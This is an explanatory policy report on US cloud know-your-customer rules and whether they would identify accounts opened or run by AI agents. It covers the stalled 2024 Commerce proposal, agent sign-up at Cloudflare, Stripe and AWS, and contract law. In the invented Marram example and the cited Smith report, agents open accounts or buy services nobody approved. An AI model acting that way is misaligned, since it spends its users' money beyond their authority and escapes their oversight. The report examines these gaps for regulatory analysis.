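# Whether cloud know-your-customer rules could recognize accounts operated by AI agents

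## What are cloud know-your-customer rules, and which are in force?

Cloud know-your-customer rules require companies that rent out computing infrastructure to establish who their customers are. The United States has been working on such rules since January 2021, mainly for foreign customers. The Commerce Department published a complete draft in January 2024 but has not made it law as of December 2026. India has required cloud companies to keep customer records since 2022.

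Renting cloud infrastructure, also called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), means paying a company to use computers in its data centers. The company owns and maintains the machines, and the customer gets processing power, storage or network capacity on which it can run software of its choice. A customer typically opens an account on a website, enters a payment method and has a working server a few minutes later, which it can delete just as quickly.

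Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from banking. American banks must maintain a customer identification program (CIP), which is a written procedure for collecting and verifying each new customer's identifying details, and must keep the records so that investigators can trace money to a person. This duty is part of the law around the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute against money laundering, and regulators keep extending it to new businesses. In June 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking regulators proposed a CIP duty for companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency (RegAlert, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

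In its first public notice on the cloud rules, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked how the cloud business differs from the industries that FinCEN's customer due diligence rules cover, such as banking. The bank model fits the cloud imperfectly. Anisha Steephen, a former Treasury adviser, argued in American Banker's *Experts celebrate White House reversal on bank citizenship EO*, during a dispute over whether banks should collect citizenship data, that bank checks exist to verify identity, not legal status. The American cloud rules require providers to verify foreign customers, so a provider must sort foreign customers from American ones before it knows whose identity to verify. Commerce saw this difficulty in 2021 and asked whether checking foreigners would in practice force providers to check everybody.

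An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, accounts and payments to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Someone who wants a website might give an agent a description and a budget and leave it to rent the server, install the software and fix whatever breaks. The account holder is the person or organization that contracts with the cloud company, and the operator is whoever or whatever gives the account its instructions. In an ordinary business account, the operator is the customer or one of its employees, so checking the customer largely checks the operator too. When an agent operates the account, the provider can know who owes the bill without knowing that software is making the decisions.

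### The problem behind the rules

The American rules were written with human attackers in mind. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to attack critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, American servers attract these hackers for two reasons. A domestic internet address lets hostile traffic blend in with ordinary American traffic, and the National Security Agency, which watches foreign networks, may not monitor American ones.

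The Commerce Department's 2021 notice described hackers who destroy the evidence of what they did and move to another service. By the time an investigator has traced an attack to a particular server and served a legal demand on the company that rented it out, the server is gone. Only the company's customer records remain, and they may contain very little. Cloud companies and others who responded to the notice reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most ask for an email address and a means of payment.

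Foreign resellers rent capacity from an American provider and sell it on, which makes the end user harder to trace. The American company knows the reseller, but the reseller may never have asked who its own customer was, which leaves little for a US legal demand to retrieve. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that, besides losing the suspect, the government has trouble finding other victims and helping them defend their networks when it doesn't know who controls a server.

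Identity checks may not fix this. Some commenters on the 2021 notice argued that malicious actors are savvy enough to get around verification, for instance with false names or forged documents, and that is surely true of some of them. But Commerce also had a more modest aim than keeping every attacker out. It asked in 2021 whether providers could add vetting by people, such as having a third party vouch for a customer, to deter attackers from acquiring replacement infrastructure. If each new server requires a new and convincing identity, attackers take longer to move and leave more evidence. This benefit shrinks as identities become easier to produce, and the 2021 commenters did not have to consider software that could fill in the forms.

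### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The legal authority for US cloud know-your-customer rules comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat restrict dealings with foreign persons. President Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694 on 1 April 2015. President Trump relied on that declaration when he signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, according to a client note by Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*.

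Executive Order 13984 directed the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations that would impose duties on cloud companies, but it has never imposed any itself. Within two days of the order, lawyers wrote in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that it would bring KYC-type requirements to many technology companies if the government implemented it.

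Section 1 of the order directs Commerce to set minimum standards for verifying the identity of a foreign person who opens or maintains an account. The standards cover the documents and procedures a provider must use, the records it must keep, and limits on who else may see those records. The regulations must not unduly burden providers, and they must let the Secretary exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, for example where the provider already follows good security practice against abuse.

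Section 2 gives the Secretary two "special measures", which closely resemble the Treasury's power of the same name against foreign banks and jurisdictions that it links to money laundering. The first lets the Secretary forbid or set conditions on accounts for people located in a foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of foreign persons there offer or obtain American cloud products for malicious cyber activity. The second allows the same restrictions on a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary must weigh the competitive harm to American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effect on national security, law enforcement and foreign policy.

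On 24 September 2021, Commerce published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. It took comments until 25 October and received only 21, though the rule could affect every American hosting company. Most commenters expected a real burden and wanted Commerce to weigh it against the security benefit. Several preferred a risk-based approach, in which each provider adjusts its checks to its own customers and threats. The bureau later drafted standards that take account of a provider's size, complexity and risk profile. Many commenters hoped for a list of best practices that would exempt companies that followed them, while others thought any exemption would defeat the order's purpose.

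In the notice, Commerce asked whether providers collect information on the "true users" of their products, and what it would cost them to start. Commerce was asking about resale and meant people further down a chain of contracts. But the question also bears directly on accounts with a hidden operator, and it shows that officials in 2021 already regarded the name on the account as only part of what they needed to know.

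The next step came two years later, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. Two of its paragraphs dealt with cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to require providers to report when a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities that could assist malicious cyber activity, and to cut off foreign resellers that would not report the same about their own customers. Under section 4.2(d), providers would have to ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers.

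The proposal of 29 January 2024 combined the two orders in a single draft and was open for comment until 29 April 2024. By then the cloud industry had made its opposition clear.

### What the proposal counts as infrastructure

Under the proposal, only companies that provide an "IaaS product" would have to check their customers. The bureau defines this as a product or service that gives the customer processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, and on which the customer can deploy and run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. The definition covers free and trial offerings, virtual servers (where many customers share one physical machine) and dedicated servers (where one customer has the machine to itself). It applies whether the provider helps to configure and maintain the system or only keeps it available.

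One dispute in 2021 was how broadly to define the term. Many commenters wanted it as broad as possible, to cover more malicious activity. Others worried about the effect on companies that sell only "platform as a service" (ready-made environments for building applications) or "software as a service" (finished programs that customers use over the internet). The condition that customers can run their own software excludes most finished programs. For example, an online accounting package doesn't let users install other software.

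The bureau read its definition broadly in borderline cases. It included content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website on servers around the world so that pages load quickly; proxy services, which pass a customer's traffic through another machine and so hide where it started; and domain name resolution, which translates a web address into the numerical address of the machine behind it. These services fit the condition about software a little awkwardly, since the user of a simple proxy installs nothing on it. The bureau seems to have reasoned that in each case the customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else owns and manages.

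The proposed definition excludes domain name registration because a registrar sells the right to use a name and supplies no computing resource with it. Under the proposal, an attacker or AI agent setting up a website would face an identity check when renting the server, and perhaps another when adding a proxy, but none when buying the domain name. Many commenters had already raised a related problem, urging Commerce to help investigators get records from domain registries and registrars. Those records have been harder to obtain since the European Union's data protection regulation took effect.

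The duties would apply to any US person that offers such products, whether it runs the machines or resells another provider's capacity. In 2021, commenters who addressed foreign subsidiaries of US companies asked Commerce to exclude them, arguing that Order 13984 does not cover them.

### What fell with Order 14110

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The revocation removed the authority for only part of the 2024 proposal. The bureau had tied each part of the proposal to a section of one of the two orders it was based on, so it is fairly easy to tell which parts were affected.

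| Part of the 2024 proposal | Authority | Since 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers identify foreign customers, verify them and keep records | Order 13984, section 1 | Stands |
| Exemptions for providers with good practices against abuse | Order 13984, section 1 | Stands |
| Special measures against jurisdictions or particular foreign persons | Order 13984, section 2 | Stands |
| Foreign resellers verify their own foreign customers | Order 14110, section 4.2(d) | Lost its stated basis |
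| Providers and foreign resellers report the training of certain large AI models | Order 14110, section 4.2(c) | Lost its basis |

The table's reseller row is less settled than it looks. Order 13984 requires regulations on verifying foreign persons who act as "a lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud products, and a reseller's customer looks much like a sub-lessee. Commerce evidently thought so in 2021, when it asked about tracking lessees through resellers, two years before Order 14110. It could try to restore part of the reseller duty under Order 13984. A provider that objected could argue that President Biden would hardly have needed section 4.2(d) of Order 14110 if Order 13984 already gave Commerce that power. Neither argument has been tested, because Commerce has issued no final rule for anyone to challenge.

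Order 13984 contains nothing like the training reports, so the proposal loses its only provisions about AI. Those provisions would have done little to reveal an agent at work, because they concerned foreign customers who use rented machines to build a powerful model. An agent that rents a small server to host a website or scan a network trains nothing, so it would not have triggered a report. For an account run by an agent, the provision that matters is the identity check on the account holder, which rests on the surviving order.

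### The position in December 2026

No U.S. rule now in force requires cloud infrastructure companies in general to identify their customers. Sanctions law bars them from dealing with people and organizations on the government's lists, but it doesn't require any particular check at sign-up.

The national emergency behind the surviving order, Order 13984, is still in effect. It was declared in 2015 and lapses unless the president renews it every year, and President Trump last renewed it on 24 March 2026. The renewal notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and mentions one revocation, of Order 14110. It also lists two later orders on the same emergency, 14144 of January 2025 and 14306 of June 2025. The list is good evidence that no president has revoked Order 13984, but weaker evidence that the order's wording is unchanged, because a renewal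 notice need not record amendments.

The proposal's progress is easiest to follow in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation, sorted by stage. The 2024 proposal's identifier is RIN 0694-AJ35. (The 2021 notice had a different one, 0605-AA61, from before the Bureau of Industry and Security took over the work.) The rule looked close to completion at the end of 2024, when Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) placed it among the bureau's rules at the final stage, but Order 14110 was revoked three weeks later.

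Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the bureau's proposed and final rules in the next edition, for spring 2025, and the cloud identity rule is no longer among them. The revocation of Order 14110 may not be the reason, because another rule with roots in that order, on reporting by developers of advanced AI models, stayed on the list. Commerce may have had other priorities.

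Commerce did not announce an end to the proposed cloud rule either. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not include the rule among Commerce's completed or withdrawn trade rules in its summary of the spring 2025 agenda. The firm's summary of the 2026 agenda covers rules due within a year, longer-term work, completed rules and withdrawn rules, and it doesn't mention the cloud rule in any of these groups. Both summaries are selective, so the firm may have left the rule out because of its topic, but that is less likely because it published a notice about the proposal in 2024.

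The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists five sets of regulations that the bureau administers and three priority actions for the year: a new framework for AI chip exports, a procedure for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. Neither list includes cloud customer identification.

In spring 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, though its summary relied on a copy of the document from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* listed the status as "processing consultation", with no event after the comment period closed in April 2024. Policy trackers often go out of date, and these two might have missed a quiet withdrawal.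 Together with the agendas, though, they suggest that the rulemaking is most likely dormant. Commerce has not finished it and has probably not formally withdrawn it. An administration that wanted the identity checks could revive them under Order 13984, with or without a new round of comments.

Two other American measures are easy to confuse with this one. One is a planned rule on "cloud computing products and services", listed in the agendas for 2024 and 2025 under a program for securing the technology supply chain. It concerns cloud services that companies tied to foreign adversaries supply to Americans, and does not deal with identifying the customers of American providers.

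The second is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over foreign access to controlled technology through the cloud. Export law has traditionally dealt with things that cross a border, and the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau's interim rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, even though the bill had not passed. That rulemaking is separate from the 2024 proposal. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors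 will have to reintroduce it.

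## How does an AI agent open, pay for and run a cloud account?

An AI agent needs three things before it can run software in the cloud: an account with a provider, a way to pay, and a credential showing that its requests come from that account. Before 2026, a person usually had to get all three and give them to the agent. Under a protocol that Cloudflare (2026) and the payments company Stripe launched on 30 April, the agent can get them itself once a person has signed in, accepted the terms and supplied a payment method. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had moved partly in the same direction by September.

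### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

Cloudflare hosts websites and applications on its own worldwide network and sells domain names. Its protocol with Stripe runs through a service called Stripe Projects, which was in open testing at launch. The user installs Stripe's command-line program (one that takes typed commands), signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The user can then tell an agent to build something and put it online at a new address.

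The agent first runs a command that returns a catalog of the services that Cloudflare and the other participating companies sell. It then picks services based on the user's request and any preferences they have given. The user needn't know which companies are in the catalog, so someone who asks for a bakery website may end up with a hosting company they never chose by name.

When the agent requests a service, Stripe confirms to Cloudflare who the signed-in user is. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the user is asked to grant access through OAuth, a common standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning the password. If not, Cloudflare creates an account immediately, without anyone visiting a sign-up page. Render, another hosting company in the scheme, also says it handles the first request for an account without a browser.

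Cloudflare then sends back an API token, a string of characters that software attaches to each request to prove it may use the account. Stripe's program stores the token and makes it available to the agent, which can now upload code and put a site online. According to Render, the protocol's commands can also replace a credential or remove a service the user no longer needs.

When the agent buys a paid service, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to bill the customer, and the agent never sees a card number. By default, Stripe caps the agent's spending at 100 dollars a month per provider, and the user can raise the cap. An agent that bought from five providers could therefore spend 500 dollars a month under the default cap. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a developer, Patrick Hughes, who imagined an agent stuck in a loop that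 runs up 400 dollars overnight on a five-dollar task. That would require either several providers or a user who had raised the cap.

Stripe's attestation is less thorough than a bank's identity check. Cloudflare learns that Stripe has a signed-in user with a particular email address and, for paid services, that it can bill that user through Stripe. Cloudflare describes no passport or company record being shared, so anything more depends on what Stripe knows about the user.

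Other platforms can take Stripe's place. Cloudflare calls this role the "Orchestrator" and opens it to any platform with signed-in users. For instance, a company that sells a coding agent could make one request to Cloudflare and receive a new account for its user and a token to run it. Such a platform might count as a reseller under the 2024 proposal. Stripe also offers platforms a Provisioning API, which lets their servers order services for their users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* tells platforms to check that the user has authority over the account and not to let a coding agent call the service directly. The agent's request therefore has to pass through the platform's servers, where the platform can refuse it.

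### The steps that still need a person

The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol leaves the legal and financial steps to the user and most of the technical work to software.

| Step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Sign in to Stripe | The user |
| Choose a provider and a service | The agent |
| Grant access to a Cloudflare account that already exists | The user |
| Create a new Cloudflare account | Cloudflare, relying on Stripe's attestation |
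| Accept Cloudflare's terms of service | The user |
| Add a payment method, if Stripe has none on file | The user |
| Start a subscription, buy a domain name, put the software online | The agent |

Users do much of their part only once. Someone who has signed in, accepted the terms and put a card on file may have nothing left to do when the agent returns a month later for another service. InfoQ adds one more human step, the decision to merge the agent's code into the main version of a program. Software teams do this by habit, but Cloudflare doesn't list it as a requirement, so an agent working for someone who skips this step can publish code that no person has read.

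Cloudflare's demonstration video suggests how much the agent decides between these steps. According to a commenter quoted by InfoQ, the prompt asked for the domain name superseal.club, but the agent chose superseal.cc. If the commenter is right, a user in that position would pay for a name that no person had picked.

In its full announcement of the launch, Cloudflare wrote that agents act on behalf of their users, but in a shorter summary on its blog it wrote that "agents can now be Cloudflare customers". The steps fit the full announcement better, because a person accepts the terms and pays. That makes the person, or the company they represent, the account holder, and the agent the operator.

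### Accounts that nobody signs up for

Some agents work in the background with nobody at the keyboard, and a sign-in page stops them. Cloudflare later introduced temporary accounts for these agents. According to Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, an agent can now put a website or application online before anyone has an account.

If an agent tries to publish something through Cloudflare's command-line program without being signed in, the program prints a message about the option of using a temporary account. The agent repeats the command with that option, and Cloudflare creates an account, issues a token and returns a link that a person can use to claim the account. For 60 minutes, the agent can test its work and publish any number of new versions. If a person follows the link within that time and signs up, they keep everything, including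 any databases. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the account.

Software can run on Cloudflare's network for up to an hour in a temporary account that has an operator but no named account holder. An hour is too short to host a business, but it may be long enough for hackers who abandon their servers quickly. Cloudflare limits these accounts in some ways, but Chatterjee and colleagues do not say what records it keeps after deleting one. The 2024 proposal would not exempt these accounts for being free.

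Cloudflare has also worked with WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, on auth.md, a method that any online service can adopt to let agents open accounts through OAuth. If many services adopt it, agent sign-up will no longer be limited to a few providers.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

InfoQ reported in May 2026 that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all required a person to create the account and manage its credentials by hand. AWS has since begun offering some new customers a simpler sign-up that leads straight to an agent.

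The customer starts with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. According to AWS, the customer then enters a name, confirms the email address with a code, sets a password and gives contact details. AWS may also ask for a payment method, on which it places a one-dollar hold for three to five days to verify the account and prevent fraud. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that most new customers don't need to enter a credit card. They start with 100 dollars of credit and a "project", which is one AWS account plus settings for sharing it with colleagues.

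The agent starts work after the sign-up. Micah Walter, who works for AWS, signed in with his Google account and pasted a block of text from the first screen into his coding agent. The agent installed AWS's tools and got him logged in. Walter then asked for a small web service that hands out numbers in sequence. The agent offered some designs, built the service from three AWS products and put it online within minutes. It also set the permissions that let the three products reach each other, so Walter never wrote an access rule.

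On the paid plan, the customer can set a monthly spending limit of 20 dollars or more for each project, and AWS pauses the project when spending reaches it. Like Stripe's cap, the limit keeps the agent within a budget even if no one watches what it buys.

A stronger claim appeared in late November, when Ganglani (2026) reported in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* that an AWS employee, Rohini Gaonkar, had used a single prompt to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open a new AWS account. The agent used a sign-up tool that AWS offers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools. AWS then gave temporary credentials directly to the agent. Ganglani says the agent created the account from end to end, with one approval by a person.

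AWS's list of steps suggests that a person probably did something else as well. The sign-up requires logging in at Google or a similar company, entering an emailed code and choosing a password. An agent with control of the user's browser and inbox might manage all of that, but Ganglani doesn't show that this one did. More likely the agent started the sign-up, the user logged in, and the agent collected the credentials. AWS's documentation for its China regions supports this, since it rules out creating a standalone account by a software command alone, but it may not have been updated for the new sign-up.

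Once it has access, an agent can work for up to 90 days before a person has to grant access in a browser again, because its tools can renew its 12-hour credentials. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* makes customers responsible for the charges and security of whatever the agent creates, and for any action it takes on their behalf. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said "agents are customers" in an interview with Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, but he was talking about product design. AWS is rebuilding its services for agents because they need computing power within milliseconds and may run thousands of queries at once.

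It is less clear whether agents can sign up with Microsoft and Google. InfoQ's report was seven months old by December 2026, and AWS's change shows how quickly such information can go out of date. Either company may have opened its sign-up to agents since the report.

### Identities for software inside an account

Cloud providers have long issued identities to software as well as people. A program that copies files every night needs permission to read them, so the customer gives it an identity with only that permission. Google Cloud calls these identities service accounts, and Azure calls them managed identities. AWS uses Identity and Access Management (IAM) roles, which a person or program can take on temporarily.

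When several agents share a role, the customer can't easily tell which agent did what. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview feature that addresses this by giving each agent its own identity, based on information from the service on which the agent runs. Customers can then name that agent in their access rules and find its actions in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The preview works with two AWS services, one for running agents and one for running software in containers (self-contained packages). According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, AWS also announced a product at its December conference that gives a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent (an agent that carries out part of another agent's task).

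Agents on a user's own computer are harder to tell apart from the user. They may run the same commands with the same credentials, and AWS acknowledges that nobody can tell whether a person or an agent ran a command from a local terminal. It recommends routing the agent's requests through its MCP server. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an AWS product manager describes how this separates people from agents. The system relies on context keys, details attached to each request that an access rule can test. A customer could write a rule that lets employees delete a live database but lets agents only read it.

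These tools are for customers who want to control their own agents. They could also help AWS tell agents from people, but only where the customer runs its agents on a supported service or connects them through AWS's server. A customer who wanted to hide an agent could give it ordinary credentials. The identities are also created inside an existing account, so they give the provider no extra information when the account opens.

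### Payment without an account

An agent would not need an account if providers sold computing to anyone who paid. One protocol that could support such sales is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in 2025. A server responds to a request with a price, the agent's software sends a payment in digital currency, and the server then supplies what the agent asked for.

In May 2026, AWS (2026) announced a preview of a payment service for agents, built with Coinbase and Stripe. The customer connects a digital wallet and sets a spending limit for each session, and the agent can pay for web content, APIs (services that software uses directly) and the work of other agents. AWS still has a customer behind each agent because the payment service is part of its platform, but the seller may learn little more than which wallet paid.

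AWS's list of things to buy doesn't include rented servers. It is unclear whether any established provider sells general-purpose computing for a payment alone. The nearest clear case is Cloudflare's temporary accounts, which are free and last an hour. But a small seller could put a server behind an API and charge by the minute to run any code its customers send. Customers could run software of their choosing, as the 2024 proposal's definition requires, and the seller would have none of their names on file.

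### Four arrangements and an invented company

The same agent can run the same server under very different authority. An invented company, Marram Bookings Ltd, illustrates the differences. It is registered in the United Kingdom and runs reservation websites for holiday cottages. Its three owners hold 40, 35 and 25 percent. All of them live in the UK, and none is a US citizen or permanent resident. Marram uses an AI agent to look after its websites, which run on servers from an American provider.

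In the most familiar arrangement, a person opens the account and an agent works inside it. Marram's largest owner would sign up with the provider in the company's name, enter the contact details herself and then connect the agent, much as Walter did at AWS. The provider would have dealt with a person at sign-up, even if it never heard from her again.

An agent can also open an account for a named user. The owner would sign in to a platform such as Stripe and ask the agent for one new website, and the provider would create an account under her email address. The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol is built around this case. Because she asked for a specific website, she would recognize the account if an investigator called. But Ganglani points out that an account opened through AWS's agent route starts outside the employer's existing group of accounts. If an employee's agent opened one for company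 business, the provider might have only the employee's name.

Under a standing mandate, an organization gives an agent general permission to open and run accounts, and the agent decides when it needs one. AWS already supports part of this. Software with access to a company's main account can create more accounts for the company with a single command, and AWS knows which company they belong to. An agent that goes to a new provider still needs a person or a platform to vouch for it.

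Marram's owners gave its agent standing instructions to keep the websites online and spend no more than 1,500 pounds a month. The largest owner signed in to a payment platform once, accepted the American provider's terms for the company and added the company card. The provider allows the same platform login to be used to open more accounts on those terms. In March the agent opens an account and moves three websites to it. In July, ahead of the school holidays, it opens another account under a different company email address, rents six more servers and pays from the same card. It closes that account in September. None of the owners approved the July account, and they learn of it when their accountant asks about the bill. The provider has the company's name, two email addresses and a payment token, and cannot tell from these that software made the decisions.

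An agent acts without anyone's authority when it opens or uses an account that nobody asked for and no permission covers. Published evidence includes mild cases. For example, *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that signed its user up for services he had not requested. Marram's agent would be acting without authority if it opened an account for a purpose unrelated to the websites. The provider would still charge the company card and hold the same details as it does for the July account.

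## Whom would the 2024 proposal treat as the customer?

The 2024 proposal would treat the account holder as the customer, even if an AI agent opened the account. The agent itself could not be the customer, because the proposed definition covers only people and organizations. When an agent signs up on behalf of a company, the company would be the customer, and the provider would have to find out who owns and controls it. The provider would usually find someone who can answer for the account, but would learn nothing about the agent from this search. It could stop early if the company is American, and it might find nobody if no individual controls the company.

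### Why an agent cannot be the customer

Section 7.301 of the proposed rule, which AGORA reproduces, defines a "customer" as an individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. An "individual" is any natural person, meaning a human being. An "entity" is a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, "group, subgroup, or other organization". A "person" is an individual or an entity, and an "account" is a formal business relationship for supplying infrastructure to a person, with recorded details of the transactions.

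An agent is not a natural person, so it could only qualify as an entity. A dozen agents working together would probably not count as a "group", because the other items in the list are organizations that people form, and courts usually interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. The group would also have to contract with the provider, and American law does not let software be a party to a contract in its own right.

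The same section defines an "AI system," a term that fits an agent, as any software or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security took that definition from Order 14110, the source of the duty to report the training of large models, but the provisions on identity checks do not use it. Those provisions would treat an agent like a web browser, as a means by which the customer sends requests.

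The customer is whoever contracts with the provider, so a small difference at sign-up can change who the customer is. Marram's largest owner accepted the American provider's terms on behalf of the company, so Marram Bookings Ltd is the customer. If she had signed in to the payment platform as a private individual, she would probably be the customer herself. The provider would then check one person in the United Kingdom and have no reason to ask about the other two owners, even though the same agent would be running the same websites.

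The duty to check a customer also depends on which company the customer contracts with. The bureau agreed with commenters who wanted to exclude foreign subsidiaries, and proposed that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not itself count as a US provider. If Marram contracted with the provider's European subsidiary, the subsidiary would have no duty to check Marram unless it counted as a foreign reseller.

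The proposal's definition of an account may not cover Cloudflare's temporary accounts, which an agent can use for 60 minutes before a person claims them by following a link and signing up. A provider could argue that it has no formal business relationship with anyone until then. Commerce could reply that someone is already running software on the provider's machines and that an hour is enough to do harm. The wording seems to favor the provider, since the relationship must be with a person and no person has signed up yet.

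### How software can commit its user to a contract

The proposal does not explain when someone "contracts" with a provider, so that depends on ordinary contract law. Marram is British, but American providers' terms often specify that a US state's law applies, and US law has had rules on contracts made by software since about 2000.

Most of these rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted it. UETA calls a program an "electronic agent" if a person uses it to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a human reviewing each step. The definition also covers software simpler than today's AI agents, such as a factory's system for reordering parts.

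Section 14 of UETA covers contracts formed by such software. Under Minnesota's version, Minnesota Statutes (2025), the electronic agents of two parties can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also make a contract, as when a shopper buys from an automated store. Marram's July account falls under the first rule because the company's agent requested the account, the provider's automated system granted it, and nobody at either company was watching.

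Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under both statutes, then, a lack of human involvement does not by itself make a contract unenforceable. But neither statute binds people to everything done by the programs they use, so a provider that wants to hold Marram to a contract must still show that the act was Marram's.

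In most cases the provider can easily show that whoever uses an agent is responsible for the account it opens. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. For the July account, the provider would point to the login, the company card and the owners' standing instructions. The owners never approved that particular account, but they set up the arrangement that produced it. The provider could win this argument without having known that an agent was involved.

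An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a harder case. Suppose Marram's agent opened an account to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. If a human employee had done so, a court would ask whether Marram had led the provider to believe that the employee had authority. That test was developed for people who act for others, and it is unclear how far it extends to software, which has no legal standing of its own. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that could learn and change their own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt UETA's definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

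A court would probably still hold Marram responsible, because Marram chose the agent, gave it the login and the card, and could have prevented the misuse more easily than the provider. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that purchasing agents can probably make binding transactions for their users, though an individual may be able to cancel if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That exception is for individuals, so it would be of little use to a company.

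If a court did decide that the act was not Marram's, the account would have no customer under the proposal, because Marram would never have contracted for it and the agent could not have done so. The provider would have checked the identity of a company that had nothing to do with the account. The same problem would arise if a thief gave an agent a stolen login, except that the thief would be a real person whom the provider had failed to identify.

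### The owners behind the company

When the customer is an entity such as a company, the proposal would require the provider to identify and verify the entity's beneficial owners as well as the entity. The Bureau of Industry and Security based this on Order 13984, which underlies the identity checks and defines a person as an individual or an entity. A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

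All three of Marram's owners qualify, with 40, 35 and 25 percent. The third qualifies only because the threshold is "at least" 25 percent. The provider would have to identify each of them, although it has dealt only with the largest owner. If investigators later asked about the July account, the provider could give them the names of three people who could explain the agent's instructions and switch it off. The test therefore works quite well for an ordinary small company, even when an agent makes the daily decisions.

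It works less well if Marram has five owners with 20 percent each, because none of them reaches the 25 percent needed to qualify by ownership. Someone could then qualify only through substantial control, which the proposal does not define. The bureau asked the public what the phrase should mean.

Two Treasury rules show what a definition could look like. The rule for banks requires a company that opens an account to name at least one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The rule for a federal register of company owners, written under the Corporate Transparency Act, counts senior officers, people who can appoint or remove them, and people who direct or substantially influence important decisions. A director of the five-owner Marram would be a natural choice under the first rule and would very likely qualify under the second. UK law requires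 every company to have at least one human director, so there would always be somebody to name. The Commerce proposal has neither the bank rule's minimum of one person nor the register rule's list.

The agent makes substantial control harder to judge. In the five-owner company, the agent chooses the provider, rents the servers and spends the money. A provider might well decide that a human manager with those powers had substantial control, but the agent cannot be a beneficial owner because it is not an individual. An employee who writes the agent's instructions might not qualify either, because the test concerns control over the customer, not its cloud account. The person who knows most about what the agent is doing could therefore be missing from the provider's list of beneficial owners.

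The verb "exercises" is another difficulty. Directors who could overrule an agent but never do so have control without obviously exercising it. Commerce would presumably want to count them, since otherwise directors could drop off the list by ignoring the agent, but the proposal does not state this.

### When American customers leave the rule

The proposal's identity rules do not apply to accounts opened for a customer's use if the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A US person is a citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under US law, or any person located in the United States, which includes a British tourist in New York. An AI agent running on a server in Virginia is not a US person because it is not a person.

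Changes to Marram's ownership and place of formation show how this exit works.

| Version of Marram | Beneficial owners | Would the identity rules still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| UK company, three UK owners | Three foreign individuals | Yes |
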